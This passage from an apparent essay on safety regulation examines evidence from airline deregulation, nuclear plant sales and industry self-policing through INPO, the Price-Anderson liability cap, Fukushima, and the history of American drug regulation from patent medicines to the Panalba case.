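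After deregulation, equipment failures caused a smaller share of established airlines' accidents, the opposite of what we would expect if the airlines had skimped on maintenance. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn sorted accidents by the event that set each one off. They found that between the 1970s and 1979–85, these airlines' accidents per departure fell by 54% overall and by 71% for those that began with an equipment failure. Mark Kennet examined the histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation. The engines were no more likely to shut down, so the airlines seem to have cut maintenance that was doing little good.

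Later data are less reassuring. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Savage (1999) projected the 1960–78 trend forward to the mid-1990s. Deaths per passenger mile followed the projection until five very deadly crashes in 1994–96, but accidents per departure levelled off around 1980 and ended up well above the projected trend. Most of the danger is in take-off and landing, so deaths per mile kept falling partly because flights had become longer.

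Savage doubts that deregulation caused the levelling off. Jet engines and better air traffic control had produced the rapid gains of the 1960s and 1970s, and no comparable invention followed. Airlines were still flying the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s in 1996, and he thinks they would probably have kept them under the old rules too. This is plausible, but the trend alone cannot show that deregulation did no harm, because the answer depends, as with cars, on what one assumes would have happened otherwise.

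Cheaper flights also led some people to fly instead of drive, which is much more dangerous. McKenzie and John Warner estimated that this saved about 1,700 lives a year on the roads. Rose finds that implausible because it would mean most of the growth in air travel came from people who had switched from driving. McKenzie also gives a cautious figure of 27 lives a year, based on FAA assumptions. Savage estimates that 200 to 300 lives a year were saved on the roads and that 9 to 12 more people a year died in the air. Even the lowest estimate of lives saved on the roads is larger than Savage's estimate of lives lost in the air.

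### New airlines and small ones

Barnett and Higgins thought the risk of death would have fallen further if deregulation had not let in new airlines. In 1979–86 the risk was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. These figures imply that the new airlines had about 5% of the flights and 40% of the risk.

But the estimate for new airlines comes from only three crashes, at three different companies. With so few crashes, the true risk could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to three times the estimate. Even the low end of that range is worse than the established airlines' record. McKenzie questions the assumption that established airlines would have been just as safe without deregulation. If competition had made them safer, comparing them with the newcomers would exaggerate the harm from deregulation.

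The new airlines have a better record in studies that count all accidents, most of which kill nobody. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones and found no significant difference in accidents and that, if anything, the new ones spent relatively more on maintenance. William Evans found that newcomers had about half the accident rate of established airlines, other things equal, and suggested that the FAA had watched them more closely. Rose's own research may help reconcile these results with the fatal crashes. She found that airlines with more years of operation had fewer fatal accidents, but that experience made little difference to accidents in general.

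Deregulation also let large airlines drop unprofitable routes to small towns, where commuter airlines with propeller aircraft replaced them. In 1979–85, 1.27 passengers died per million carried on commuter airlines, against 0.38 on the main jet airlines. The gap was smaller for the people affected, because the commuter airlines that took over these routes were mostly large ones with better safety records and made fewer stops. Allowing for both, Oster and Zorn put the risk at 0.87 deaths per million trips by commuter airline and 0.60 by jet. Driving the same routes would have caused about 2 deaths per million trips.

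### Profit and safety

The best evidence that competition could harm safety comes from airlines' finances. Rose followed 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each one's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) with its accidents the following year. A margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones.

The link between profit and safety was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines. For the smallest in the sample, a margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 20% fewer reported incidents, which are less serious than accidents. For the very largest, a higher margin went with more incidents. Rose suggests that the difference arises because large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year and because the public and the FAA watch them more closely. Earlier studies had found no link, but they covered only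 a few large airlines over a few years.

Rose used the previous year's profits, so her result cannot simply mean that accidents cause losses, but it could still mean that bad managers produce both low profits and accidents. Even if low profits do cause accidents, that is compatible with the good overall record. If competition had cut every airline's margin by 5 points, accidents would have been about 5% more common, an increase that the overall fall of 54% could easily have hidden. Large airlines had about four fatal accidents a year after 1978, and the lower margins would have added roughly one more every two years.

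### Selling nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a better comparison than airlines because only some of the plants moved to competitive markets. Traditionally, a local monopoly owned each plant, and state officials set its prices to cover its costs and give investors a return. After the reforms, independent companies bought almost half of the country's 103 reactors and sold the power in competitive wholesale markets. At the time, the NRC warned in its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation* that some owners might struggle to pay to operate their plants safely and to dismantle them.

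Researchers can compare the two groups of reactors, much as they compared states with and without seat-belt laws, by a method called difference in differences:

effect of sale = (change at reactors sold) − (change at reactors not sold)

If emergency shutdowns fell by 0.5 a year at the reactors that companies bought and by 0.3 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a fall of 0.2 a year. This estimate would overstate the effect if the reactors that were sold would have improved faster anyway.

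Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, applied this approach to output, using records going back to 1970. Deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found a similar increase with more years of data. Some of the gain may have come from more experienced management, since by 2012 three companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

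Running reactors harder might have made them more dangerous. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the same kind of comparison and found that safety improved after the sales. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) lists the measures that improved:

- unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, which the industry calls initiating events
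- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the NRC
- workers' exposure to radiation

She describes the individual estimates as noisy, because such events are rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the size of the improvement. They corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of research on initiating events. The effect of a sale became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse. A cautious reading is that the new owners produced about a tenth more electricity with no measurable loss of safety.

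### Why an outage costs some owners more than others

The likely reason is that a shutdown is much more expensive for an owner that sells at market prices. A reactor costs little to run once built, so nearly all the revenue from an extra hour of operation is profit. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts that profit at about $120,000 an hour for a typical plant. A two-week shutdown therefore costs the owner about $40 million.

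Suppose $2 million of extra maintenance would cut the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points. The maintenance saves an independent owner $4 million on average, so it is worth doing. A monopoly that can recover 90% of the loss from its customers saves only $400,000, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. Many of the faults that stop a reactor could also lead to an accident, so an owner that prevents them to protect its income also makes the plant safer.

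Karney (2012) found more direct evidence that owners respond to prices. Electricity is most valuable on very hot days, when people use air conditioning. For each degree above 95°F, a reactor that sold at market prices became about 0.1 percentage points less likely to be running below full power. The effect is small, but it suggests that owners scheduled maintenance to avoid the most profitable days.

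If incentives explain the improvement, it should also appear in other countries where plant owners gained more from extra output. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied reactors around the world and found clear reliability gains only in the United States and Canada. That partly fits the theory, because many reactors elsewhere remained state-owned or stayed with their old parent companies after the reforms. But the results are preliminary, and a different method, in which Benson had little confidence, gave smaller effects, possibly zero. The American result may therefore depend on more than market prices.

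### How much depended on the safety regulators

Both cases are good evidence that competition need not lower safety when a regulator enforces a minimum. They cannot show what airlines or reactor owners would do without a regulator. In nuclear power, part of the pressure to operate safely that seems to come from the market comes from the NRC. Hausman stresses that her explanation relies on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner could keep a faulty reactor running and lose nothing until it broke down.

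The profit from each hour of operation also gives owners a reason to put off inspections. In 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks in the reactor's lid. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy was a utility group that had not sold the plant, so the case is not evidence about the effect of the sales. It does show that the risk of a very expensive outage does not always make an owner look for faults in time.

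Hausman has no direct measure of the risk of a meltdown and can only presume that it rises and falls with the number of fires and malfunctions. The law limits what an owner must pay after such an accident, so its losses would be far smaller than the public's. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because there are few future profits to protect. Most of the evidence comes from years when reactors were very profitable. Cheap natural gas later cut their earnings, and two plants that had been sold, Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Vermont Yankee, closed in 2013 and 2014.

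In aviation, the FAA kept its rules after 1978 but for some years did less to enforce them. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while federal inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. An FAA official admitted that the agency had mostly skipped routine inspections while it certified new airlines. Official investigators partly blamed weak FAA oversight for the crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington in 1982. Yet the overall accident rate did not rise. Airlines may have had enough reasons of their own to be careful, or they may have kept habits they learned under earlier inspections. Moses and Savage think nobody can know how close the country came to a worse safety record.

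In 1978, the same year Congress deregulated fares, the FAA made its safety rules for commuter airlines much stricter. It required better pilot training, more maintenance and more safety equipment, and the passenger death rate fell by more than half. Savage attributes most of the improvement to the larger turboprop aircraft that the airlines bought as traffic grew. Market pressure may also have helped. Even before the new rules, commuter airlines in a network run by Allegheny, a large jet airline, were about as safe as the jets. Allegheny had its own reputation to protect, although the network may also have had better routes and equipment.

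*Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), a study commissioned by the NRC, covered American airlines and railways and British nuclear power, where safety regulation had continued. It relied on interviews and earlier research, so it cannot measure effects as well as the comparison of reactors can. It concluded that deregulation was compatible with a reasonable safety record, but found some harm in all three industries from financial pressure, mergers, job cuts and greater use of contractors.

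## Why early airlines sought regulation and nuclear operators policed one another

The first American airlines lobbied Congress for a federal safety law, and in 1979 the owners of nuclear plants set up their own inspectorate. Both groups did so largely because the public could not tell careful operators from careless ones, so one company's accident hurt all the others.

Suppose 20 companies run similar plants, and an accident at one costs its owner $500 million and each of the other 19 companies $100 million in lost business. An inspection programme that costs $10 million a year would cut one plant's yearly chance of an accident by a percentage point. That is worth $5 million a year to the owner and $1 million to each rival, so no company would pay for it alone. But it is worth $24 million a year to all 20 together, so they have good reason to make the owner accept inspection if they can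 find a way to enforce it.

### Barnstormers and airlines

After the First World War the US government sold thousands of military training planes. Pilots known as barnstormers or "gypsies" bought them for a few hundred dollars each and toured the country performing stunts and selling rides. Nobody licensed the pilots or inspected the planes. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reported figures for 1922 from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade body.

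| | Established companies | Gypsy pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | about 600 | about 600 |
| Accidents | 12 | 122 |
| People injured | 7 | 100 |

The chamber wanted a federal law, so it had a reason to make the gypsy fliers look bad. Its figures also do not show how much each group flew. Later estimates suggest a smaller gap. *Growing Safer*, a newspaper article from 1930, put American deaths at one per 500,000 miles of commercial flying and one per 200,000 miles of joy-riding, sport and taxi flights. Organised flying could be dangerous too. About a sixth of the Post Office's airmail pilots died in 1920. By 1925 the service was flying 2.5 million miles with one fatal accident, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*.

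Newsreels featured stunt flying and crashes, and many Americans came to think of aviation as a dangerous sideshow. In 1921 more than fifty executives petitioned the president for federal leadership. Manufacturers hoped government certificates would drive out bad designs and reassure the public. The companies could not do this themselves, because anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy a plane and ignore them.

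Airlines also had motives unrelated to safety. They feared that each state would write its own rules, and they wanted the government to pay for beacons and emergency landing fields. Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, argued that no private company would build beacons that its competitors could use for free. A 1925 law let private airlines carry the mail, which gave investors more to lose if flying kept its bad reputation.

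*Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, by Downs, describes a divided aviation lobby whose members often could not agree on what to do. Downs considers Hoover's claim that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it not quite accurate. Aviation Week (1925), then called Aviation, warned manufacturers and operators about strict regulation. Other opponents distrusted federal interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Government Role in Civil Aviation*. A board that President Coolidge appointed to study aviation heard 99 witnesses, about half of them fliers, and recommended a federal bureau.

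The Air Commerce Act, which Coolidge signed in May 1926, required the government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short biography of the first federal aviation regulator, the first rules came out that December and set a $500 fine for failing to apply for a licence. But the licensing rules covered only aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, so a barnstormer who stayed in one state could avoid them.

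The act did not make flying safe quickly. American airlines had 51 accidents in 1929, which killed 61 people, although they were flying much more than before. Aircraft, engines and radio navigation improved over the following decade, so it is hard to say how much of the later progress in safety came from licensing. The episode is better evidence that firms wanted regulation than that regulation made flying safer.

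### Collisions in shared airspace

From 1935 a group of airlines, with federal encouragement, set up centres to keep their aircraft apart in flight. The government took over the centres in 1936. Airlines could coordinate with one another but had no authority over private or military pilots, who used the same airspace.

The limits of the federal system became obvious on 30 June 1956, when a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon. Both crews were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. According to the writer Lesley Kennedy, nobody had told the United captain that the TWA flight had changed altitude. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, but the government had done little to reduce the risk of collisions.

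In April and May 1958, two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which put one agency in charge of air traffic control for civil and military aircraft. Even a careful airline could not have given its passengers this protection, because much of the danger came from other people's aircraft.

### How airlines share safety data

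In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The FAA responded with a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. When a pilot, mechanic or controller sends in a report, NASA's analysts may telephone for details. They then remove the names, alert anyone who needs to act and add the report to a public database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually impose no penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

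Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights. If many crews approach a runway too fast, the airline can change its training before anyone crashes. In 1997 airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study such data together. Higgins reports in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the group decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. Under the usual argument for market-driven safety, they would be expected to do nearly the opposite. An airline that kept a safety discovery to itself might gain a small advantage over its rivals, but it would lose customers when those rivals crashed.

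Higgins puts an American airline passenger's risk of death at less than 1 in 98 million. That estimate predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan airport, which killed 67 people. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated a worldwide risk of 1 in 13.7 million per boarding for 2018–2022, down from 1 in 350,000 for 1968–1977. Better engines, navigation and training contributed to that improvement, as did shared data, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

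The Washington collision also shows that collecting data is not enough. Investigators found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within about a mile of each other near the airport, with less than 400 feet between them vertically. The FAA had the data and did not move the helicopter route. Data sharing also cannot reveal what a company conceals, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. And the system depends on a public regulator, because a promise not to punish pilots matters only if the FAA could otherwise punish them.

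### The limit on nuclear liability

Nuclear operators are linked by law as well as by reputation. In the 1950s electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required owners to buy that cover, provided up to $500 million more in government money, and barred claims beyond the combined amount.

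*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that Congress later phased out the government's share because a free guarantee might make owners careless. Each reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Careful and careless owners pay the same, so each has a reason to worry about the others.

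Critics call the limit a subsidy, because it spares owners the cost of insuring against larger accidents. Its yearly value per reactor is roughly

(chance of a very large accident) × (damage − limit)

If such an accident would do $200 billion of damage, the subsidy is worth $184,000 a year at odds of 1 in a million and $18.4 million at odds of 1 in 10,000. Published estimates vary almost as widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected Dubin and Rothwell's method in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

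Defenders reply that the act guarantees victims a large fund and, after a serious accident, lets them claim from it without having to prove negligence. Without the limit, victims might win larger judgments against companies that could not pay them. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability does not limit the harm. The cap is a subsidy, though probably a small one compared with the cost of a reactor. In 2024 Congress extended the act for 40 years.

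The insurers do try to distinguish safe plants from dangerous ones. Their joint company, American Nuclear Insurers, inspects reactors and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Trout, who works in insurance, cites evidence that these surcharges tend to match the judgments of other inspectors. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. The insurers had some advantage in this comparison, because by 1981 they had an accident to learn from.

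### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to believe the valve had closed. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no effect on the health of people nearby.

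A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and its operators had made the same mistake but noticed in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. As with the Dulles approach, information that could have prevented an accident was not passed on to the people who needed it.

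The clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. Other owners suffered too. The NRC licensed no new reactors for nearly a year and ordered expensive changes at existing ones. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found that the shares of electricity companies with nuclear plants fell more than those of companies without them. Chief executives concluded that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry. Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every owner of an American nuclear plant joined.

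### How INPO works

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, takes its title from the owners' dependence on one another. About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team watches operators work, inspects equipment and compares what it sees with best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5.

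Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president tells the chief executives how each plant has done. An executive with a bad rating has to sit among people who know that his plant endangers their business. The ratings also affect premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company through which owners have insured their plants against damage and lost output since 1980. The company requires its members to belong to INPO.

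American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. It is unclear how much INPO contributed, because the NRC had also stationed inspectors at every plant and tightened its rules on training and equipment. Every owner joined INPO, so there are no American reactors outside it for comparison.

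### The regulator behind INPO

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best test of INPO's power in Rees's account. INPO had criticised the plant's management privately for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then told the owner's leaders bluntly that management was to blame, and the two most senior executives left early the next year. Peer pressure may have helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

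Rees concludes that INPO needs the NRC behind it, because a company that ignores its peers knows that the NRC may then use its legal powers. The courts have also limited how far INPO can replace public rules. In 1985 the NRC agreed to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own requirements, but an appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had asked for binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993.

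The chemical industry also tried to police itself. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical makers adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. For its first decade the code had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. The nuclear and chemical programmes differ in many ways, but the comparison supports Rees's view that a shared reputation is not enough without inspections and penalties.

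INPO keeps its reports secret, arguing that plant staff speak more openly when their words will not appear in a newspaper. In 1992 an appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports from the public. Neighbours and customers therefore cannot see which plants are rated badly and put pressure on them. INPO also did not find the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse during its visits.

### Fukushima

In Japan, utilities reviewed one another's plants and a regulator oversaw them, but both the reviews and the regulator were weak. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000 an inspector reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had hidden cracks in its reactors, and officials passed his name to the company. The scandal became public in 2002. TEPCO's president resigned, and the company had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks, but the regulator stayed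 within the same ministry.

TEPCO had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for more research instead of building defences, and did not give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Radiation killed few people, if any, but the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to more than 2,000 deaths.

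A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulator and the government. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Kohta Juraku and Shin-Etsu Sugawara, who found that Japan's system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Yet the Onagawa plant, run by another company under the same regulator, was closer to the earthquake and survived. Its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea. So a careful company could protect its plant under a weak regulator, but nothing forced less careful companies to do the same.

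Onagawa's owner suffered anyway, because every reactor in Japan had stopped by May 2012 and most stayed shut for years. The government created an independent regulator in 2012, and the utilities replaced their old peer-review body with one modelled on INPO.

### Whether nuclear regulation went too far

Many people think American regulators made the opposite mistake. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost of a reactor, after adjusting for inflation. A builder might have to tear out finished work because the NRC had changed a requirement, while interest on its loans mounted. Cohen calculated that the rules cost about $2.5 billion for each life they saved, far more than society spends to save a life elsewhere.

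Regulation was only one cause of the rise in American nuclear construction costs. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to soft costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that work was done to satisfy regulators, but some resulted from poor management. The two reactors that Georgia Power finished at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original budget. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, and the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt halfway through.

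Expensive nuclear power can also lead to deaths, because the alternative has often been coal. Our World in Data puts deaths from accidents and air pollution at about 25 per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.03 from nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 1985, the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants under pressure from the NRC. Edson Severnini found that coal replaced almost all of the lost power, and that babies born where pollution rose most weighed about 5% less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan's reactors closed led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths by 2014.

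This is good evidence that closing a working reactor can do more harm than leaving it open, but weaker evidence against the rules for building and running reactors, because nobody can count the accidents those rules prevented. A meltdown also hurts the industry more than its death toll suggests, because every operator suffers for one operator's mistake. If stricter tsunami rules had prevented the Fukushima meltdowns, Japan would probably have kept its other reactors running and burned less coal and gas.

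### American reforms since 2024

Congress accepted part of the critics' case in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which cut the fees that developers of new kinds of reactor pay for NRC reviews. The act also required the commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. President Trump went further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

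The NRC has become faster. In December 2025 its staff completed the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming, designed by TerraPower. The review took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. The NRC has also become less independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

Some developers can now test their designs without involving the NRC. Another order of May 2025 let the Department of Energy authorise experimental reactors itself. The department also promotes nuclear power, and Congress had separated promotion from regulation in 1974 because it did not trust one agency to do both. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without public notice and cut more than 750 pages. Many of those pages may have been unnecessary, but an accident at a small test reactor could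 still frighten the public about the large ones.

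## Medicines, where buyers and doctors could not judge safety

Medicines are a clear case of credence goods. A doctor can prescribe a drug for years without finding out whether it works, whereas INPO's engineers can judge a good deal about a reactor by spending two weeks at the plant. Congress tightened the drug laws after each major disaster, so we can see how buyers and doctors coped under several versions of them.

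### What a doctor can learn from patients

Suppose 70% of people with an infection recover within a week without treatment, and a drug raises this to 80%. A doctor who treats 20 patients and leaves 20 untreated would see, on average, two more recoveries in the treated group. But in roughly three such comparisons out of ten, the treated patients would do no better, by chance. The doctor would need about 300 patients in each group to have a good chance of telling the drug's effect from luck.

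Rare harm is even harder to notice. If a drug causes a fatal heart attack in 1 patient in 2,000, a doctor who prescribes it to 200 people will probably see no deaths from it, and any death would look like an ordinary heart attack.

Observing many patients is not enough to judge a new drug, because doctors may give it to their sickest patients or to those most likely to recover. A controlled trial deals with this by assigning patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which.

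Doctors also have weaker incentives than ordinary buyers. Seidman points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that doctors choose the drug but neither pay for it nor take it, and that they get much of their information from the manufacturer. He cites evidence that drug companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America than in the United States, where they had to meet federal standards. The companies had the same reputations to protect in both places, so the comparison suggests that reputation alone did not make them candid.

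### Patent medicines and a poisonous elixir

In the late nineteenth century anyone could sell a medicine and claim that it cured anything. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes Clark Stanley, who boiled rattlesnakes in front of crowds to sell his Snake Oil Liniment. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false labels and required sellers to declare certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. Government chemists tested Stanley's liniment in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine.

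The labels helped buyers avoid ingredients they already feared. Sales of patent medicines containing narcotics fell by about a third, according to an estimate that the historian David Musto repeats in *The American Disease*. But buyers could not tell from a list of ingredients whether a medicine worked. In 1911, in a case about a supposed cancer treatment, the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims of a cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove the seller meant to defraud.

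In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, although medical journals had already linked the solvent to kidney damage. The law did not require a safety test. The company sent out the first bottles in early September, and the mixture poisoned 105 people, according to *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst).

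Most of the conditions for market pressure were present. The victims fell ill within weeks, and a single named product was to blame. The American Medical Association, a private body, identified the poison and warned the public. But when Massengill, the manufacturer, first telegraphed druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, it did not tell them that the product could kill. It sent a stronger warning only when the Food and Drug Administration insisted.

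Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the elixir, and with local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. At the same death rate, the whole supply would have killed some 4,000 people. The FDA could legally seize the product because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. The company paid a fine and stayed in business until a larger firm bought it in 1971.

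The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

### Thalidomide

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Its American licensee applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who had been at the agency for a month, found the evidence of safety inadequate, and later worried about reports of nerve damage. Despite dozens of visits from the company, she kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children, many of them born without arms or legs.

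The birth defects were obvious, but the drug had been on sale for four years before anyone traced them to it. They appeared months after the mother had taken the pills, and each doctor saw only a few cases.

The United States avoided a worse thalidomide disaster partly by luck. The 1938 law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for "investigation" with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, 624 of them known to be pregnant, and that ten babies had deformities as a result. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

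Congress was already considering a drug bill. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) traces it to public anger over the cost of medicines, which Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated. Thalidomide led Congress to pass a revised version as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug did what they claimed. The FDA had to approve each drug before it went on sale and could supervise trials on people. These rules were not an obvious response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative and which Kelsey had kept off the market under the old rule on safety.

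### What the market had kept on sale

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone, and the agency asked expert panels to review them. According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion, *Weinberger v. Hynson*, the panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. They found only 434 drugs effective for every use their makers claimed.

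Those figures make the old market look somewhat worse than it was, because a claim without good evidence may still be true, and companies had not previously needed to run such trials. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of the products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Even by that count, about three in ten of the drugs that doctors had been prescribing were not effective enough to stay on sale.

Panalba was a mixture of two antibiotics made by Upjohn. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reports that 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly and that it brought in 12% of the company's domestic income. Upjohn said patients had taken 750 million doses since 1957. All 30 experts on the relevant panels wanted such combinations off the market, because none worked better than its ingredients used separately. About one patient in five could expect an allergic reaction to novobiocin, one of Panalba's two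 ingredients. Careless use of antibiotic mixtures also bred resistant bacteria, which could infect people who had never taken the drugs.

In 1969 an FDA inspector found trials in Upjohn's files that the company had sponsored by 1960 but not given to the agency. In one, 50 people with pneumonia had done no better on Panalba, a drug mixture containing tetracycline, than on tetracycline alone. Upjohn said the studies supported no valid conclusions. Independent experts had criticised such mixtures for nearly two decades. The AMA's drug council called them irrational, while the AMA's journal carried pages of advertisements for them. The FDA banned future sales of Panalba in September 1969, according to a court opinion published by Justia. Time's *Clearing Out Old Medicines* noted that many doctors had gone on prescribing drugs of this kind. Panalba is strong evidence against relying on sales or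 professional opinion, because the experts' agreement had little effect on the market.

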